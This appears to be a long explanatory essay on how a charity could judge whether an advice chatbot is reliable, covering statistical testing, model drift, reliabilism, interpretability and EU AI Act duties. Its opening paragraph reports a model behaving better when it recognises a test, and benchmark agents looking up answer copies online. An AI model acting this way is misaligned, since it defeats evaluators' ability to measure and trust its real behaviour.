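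Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% in testing, so the rule of three would have put a reassuring limit on it, but the rate rose when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Researchers can also reveal a test by accident. The Princeton team found that its software had been passing agents file paths that contained the name of the GAIA benchmark, and that some agents had gone straight to websites with copies of the answers. The team has since removed the name and blocked common sites of this kind.

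*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) covers the general case where a model's behaviour depends on a hidden feature of the context. If only one test question in 10,000 has that feature, a test with 3,000 questions has a 74% chance of containing none, in which case the model will look safe. The charity could reduce the risk by mixing its test questions into ordinary traffic and having the lawyer check a random sample of real replies. That would make the test harder to recognise and bring its mix of questions closer to real use, but it still wouldn't catch very rare failures.

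### When the model changes

All of these measurements describe the system on the day it was tested. Kelly and colleagues' results include a possible case of drift between two versions of an OpenAI model. At the highest reasoning setting they tested, GPT-6.2 Astra was right all 16 times in 92.4% of families, up from 83.4% for the older GPT-6 Astra. On the "low" setting, the newer model did worse, at 74.3% against 80.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a plausible cause is that the older model used an average of 65 tokens for reasoning on this setting and the newer one only 14. A developer who switched to the newer model and left the setting on "low" would have got less reasoning.

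Sometimes the model changes without the operator switching it. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Kelly and colleagues had used the older model in the summer of 2026 to help select their questions, but it was retired before they ran the exam. Changes around the model can matter just as much, as when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code.

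The charity should therefore keep its questions and run them again after every change it hears about, and at regular intervals in case there are others. It should compare results question by question, because an unchanged average can hide new failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this by recording which tasks an agent solves on every run and applying McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status changed. Suppose the chatbot always got 180 of 200 questions right before an update. After the update, it no longer always gets 20 of those right, but it always gets 6 others right. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one test in 100, so the update has probably made the chatbot less reliable. The charity can start looking for the reason in the 20 lost questions.

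Srivastava proposes labeling each piece of test evidence with an expiry date and the exact configuration it applies to. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part, so a new refund limit would not force the charity to repeat its tests on faded paint. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. The method also works only if operators know when something has changed, and customers who use a model on someone else's servers often don't.

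## Whether a reliability claim needs an account of the internals

Suppose the charity does all of this and the results are good, but one of its trustees still objects that it shouldn't recommend a chatbot when nobody can say how it arrives at its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether she is right. Some think a properly established good record is enough. Others think a record is evidence only about conditions like those in the tests, and that people have to know the mechanism to tell where the chatbot stops being reliable.

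### Trust without understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend relying on opaque computer simulations. They call their position computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares reliable ways of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

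1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. Evidence from outside a process can establish that it is reliable.
3. Nobody has to follow every step of the process to collect this evidence.
4. So people can be justified in believing the results of a process that is opaque to them.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks the results against the world. The second is robustness analysis, the search for results that differently built models share. In their example, researchers compared two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual Italians and one that represented the populations of small areas. The third is a history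 of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Only some of this applies to a chatbot. Engineers can verify that the serving software computes the logits correctly, and Anthropic's bugs in 2025 are a good reason to do so. But there is no mathematical model of good housing advice to check the network against, so most of the evidence has to come from validation. Comparing different models can also help, unless they have all learned a mistake from the same websites.

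One objection is that the evidence may itself be unreliable. The charity's figures, for instance, are only as reliable as its lawyer's marking. Goldman's theory doesn't require people to justify the process they rely on, but Durán and Formanek want reasons for trusting each source of evidence. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Looking inside the network wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because interpretability tools need checking too.

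It is harder to say which cases a record of past success covers. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats reliability as more than past success. A reliable algorithm must tend to give true results, and the people who build and maintain it must follow sound methods. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 ID photos. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photos.

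Durán denies that this justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. Developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and a correct classification is not by itself a scientific reason to believe it. So under this version of reliabilism, the charity could not rely on a score alone either. Durán uses the example to argue against transparency, but concedes in a footnote that an explanation might show that the network ignores scientifically relevant features. Photos from other sources might also have exposed the fault.

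### Medicines that nobody could explain

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) discusses a popular comparison between AI and medicines, which the philosopher Alex John London and others make. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood. According to the comparison, if careful studies showing that a drug works are enough to justify using it, and a neural network is opaque in much the same way, then such studies can justify using the network too. London adds that theories about mechanisms can do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong.

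But a tablet is the same every time and regulators approve it for particular conditions, while a chatbot accepts any question and its developer can replace the model overnight. Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps doctors foresee problems that no trial has covered, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug that the liver breaks down in the same way.

London proposes approving AI systems only for the tasks on which people have tested them, and continuing to check them in use. This suits a program that looks for eye disease in photographs but suits a general chatbot less well, although the charity could restrict its chatbot to deposits and test it thoroughly on those.

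Holm has a different objection, which applies even if the system is reliable. Suppose an AI system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She and her doctor are supposed to decide together, and they can't weigh the recommendation against her values if nobody knows why the system recommended it over the alternatives. Holm therefore thinks validation is not enough where patients share in the decision, though it may be enough elsewhere. Similarly, a bare "no" won't help the tenant argue with her landlord, even if the chatbot is nearly always right.

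But she needs the rule about wear and tear, and a list of attention heads would not help her. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a similar distinction in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Pedeferri's summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability* (2021), explains that the causes of an output are not the same as a justification for it. For example, someone who asks a person why they gave an answer wants a justification, not a list of the neurons that fired.

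Krishnan mainly argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, and that they can often achieve those ends in other ways. On this view, calling opacity the problem confuses one possible solution, interpretability, with the problem it is meant to solve. An organisation worried about discrimination, for example, could compare a system's decisions across groups without examining its internals. This is close to the pragmatic view of interpretability research, which also starts from the goal.

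The argument is less convincing if some goals can't be reached by other means. Ruling out a very rare failure might be one of them, because a test is unlikely to trigger it. Krishnan could accept this, since the paper is not presented as a decisive case for abandoning interpretability. The trustee would still have to say what she wants to know about the chatbot that she can't learn from a test.

### Where a record stops holding

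Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, suggests one answer for medicine. Opacity matters there if it gets in the way of making sure that a system generalises, or of good joint decisions by doctors and machines. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, develop the point about generalising into an argument that testing is not enough:

1. A complex AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test.
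2. It may fail unpredictably on inputs unlike those in the tests.
3. Knowing how its parts work together helps people to anticipate what it will do with new inputs.
4. So where failures are dangerous, people should study the mechanism as well as test the system.

Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Kästner and Crook say ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. Researchers who studied the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport scanner with the same weakness could let a weapon through.

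A tester could have found this failure with pen and paper, so the example doesn't prove that anyone had to look inside the model. It shows that knowing a mechanism can suggest a test people might not otherwise think of. That is valuable, but a list of known tricks or a team paid to break the system could also suggest such tests.

The third premise also assumes knowledge that anyone assessing the system may not be able to get. Kästner and Crook want an account of how the whole network is organised. Nobody has such an account for large language models, and several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour. A wrong explanation could make people confident in the system under the conditions where it fails.

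They could reply that a partial account is useful if its predictions are accurate. Huang and colleagues' method for predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts is some evidence for this, though it worked best where they already knew how the model solved the task.

How much the charity should worry depends on how many questions fall outside its tests. Suppose a share u of tenants' questions are unlike any it has tested, and that the failure rate on the rest is at most f. Even if the chatbot gets every unfamiliar question wrong, its overall failure rate is limited:

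failure rate ≤ (1 − u)f + u

With f and u both at 1%, the limit is about 2%. With u at 20%, it is about 21%. In the first case, the charity can make a useful claim about the average without knowing anything about the network, if it checks what tenants really ask. In the second, it can claim little unless it tests more kinds of question or finds another reason to expect good answers. Even when the average is low, a tenant with an unusual question may get a bad answer, and one disastrous answer may matter more than a hundred trivial mistakes.

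### Whether explanations help people to catch mistakes

The trustee might also want explanations because they could help tenants notice when the chatbot is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested an early version of this idea in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York. Most had help from a linear model, and those who did all saw the same predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some of these people could see its weights.

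People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than the others did. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the weights corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overwhelmed people and made them miss the strange layouts. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual flats. People who saw the weights also did better at correcting mistakes in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model's.

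A chatbot's written reasons are very different from a linear model's weights, and more recent studies of written reasons have mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with several kinds of help.

| Help | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Own accuracy |
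|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Given these numbers, the AI must have been right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers would therefore have done better by always copying them. People who also read a language model's explanations did better than both the AI and everyone else, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

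*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no such benefit. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, so people's decisions were no more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made them slower. The results may differ because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, while a prediction about the world often doesn't. The tenant's case is in between, because she can check a cited rule if she can find it.

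*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies within the explanation and links to sources both reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Contradictions can therefore warn a reader who notices them, and training a model to sound consistent would remove that warning unless it also removed the errors. Links have a limit too, because few people look at the evidence behind them, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes.

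Experts can be misled as well. In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which Holm discusses, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue against using current methods of explaining AI outputs to justify single medical decisions. A heat map, for example, marks the area of a lung scan that most affected a diagnosis, but it doesn't show what about that area mattered. Doctors have to fill the gap, and they are likely to assume that the system responded to whatever they find important. The three prefer to rely on "thorough and rigorous validation" in many different groups of patients.

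Holm replies that a written description could accompany the heat map, and that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. The ideal gas law describes no actual gas exactly, yet it helps people understand gases. This answers the complaint, which Rudin also makes, that an explanation must be wrong because it simplifies. But it doesn't solve the practical problem, because the written description also has to be faithful to the network, and a plausible but false one could mislead readers more than a heat map.

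The debate in medicine may come down to how much the system does on its own. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both test results and some kind of explanation. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The charity's chatbot would probably not be high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a public benefit could be.

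The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for each system must state how accurate it is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".

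The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A model could keep its accuracy at 90% for years while changing which questions it gets wrong, so consistent performance doesn't guarantee consistent answers. The article also requires resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", but doesn't specify how much disagreement between answers is acceptable.

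Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision. They have this right if an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system from Annex III and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful. The tenant couldn't use it against the charity, because the charity only gives her advice and doesn't make decisions about her.

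Testing alone could meet some of these duties but not others:

| Duty | Could testing alone meet it? |
|---|---|
| State the system's accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Yes |
| Perform consistently over its lifetime (Article 15) | Tests can show whether it does, if the provider repeats them |
| Withstand faults and attacks (Article 15) | No. It also takes backups, secure data and other engineering |
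| State foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13) | Partly. Foreseeing untested circumstances takes some knowledge of the system or its use |
| Let users interpret the output (Article 13) | No. At the least, someone has to document what the output means |
| Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision (Article 86) | No. It takes records of how the organisation reached that decision |

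None of these duties explicitly requires a detailed account of the model's internal mechanisms. Under Article 86, an organisation might have to say that a score from the system counted for half of a decision and that the applicant's income was the other main factor. It is less clear whether the organisation must also say what produced the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must learn enough to challenge the decision effectively.

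Kästner and Crook see a reason to study mechanisms in Article 14 of the Act, under which human overseers should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. That is a natural reading, but an overseer could also learn many of a system's limitations from tests.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

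The postponement doesn't cover Article 86. The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* leaves it under the general rule, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027, and it is unclear how much effect the right to an explanation has before then.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The trustee and her colleagues may simply have different claims in mind when they call the chatbot reliable. The table starts with the weakest.

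| Claim about the chatbot | Evidence it would need | Does it need an account of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| "It passed these tests" | The questions, replies, settings and marking | No |
| "It gets at least 99% of tenants' current questions right" | Enough independent trials on a fair sample of real questions | No |
| "Rewording a question rarely changes its answer" | Many realistic versions of each question | No, though one could suggest wordings to try |
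| "It will do as well next year" | Notice of changes, repeated tests and checks on what tenants ask | No, but it needs information from the operator |
| "It will cope with kinds of question nobody has tested" | Success on several kinds held back from development, or a mechanism that predicts such successes | Not always, but it could add strong support |
| "We know when it will fail" | An explanation that predicts failures on new questions, and a search for failures it misses | Usually, unless the failures follow a simple outward pattern |
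| "It cannot fail in this way" | A proof that covers every possible input, or a barrier outside the network that blocks the failure | Yes for a proof about the network, no for a barrier |

The charity can make the first four claims without interpreting the model, as long as it does the work each claim requires. A tested mechanism would help most with the fifth, because success on one unfamiliar topic is weak evidence of success on the next. It would not replace the tests, because people also need evidence that the mechanism they found is the one the model is using.

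Nobody can currently prove much of the last kind about what a large language model will say. Even a complete account of the weights would not be enough, because a bug in the serving software could still change the answer. But the charity could make some failures impossible. To prevent the chatbot from showing tenants an invented law, for example, it could use ordinary software that displays only passages its lawyer has approved, and let the model only choose among them. Engineers can verify a program that simple, and the safeguard would hold whatever happened inside the network. The model could still choose the wrong passage, and the charity would have to test it to find out how often.
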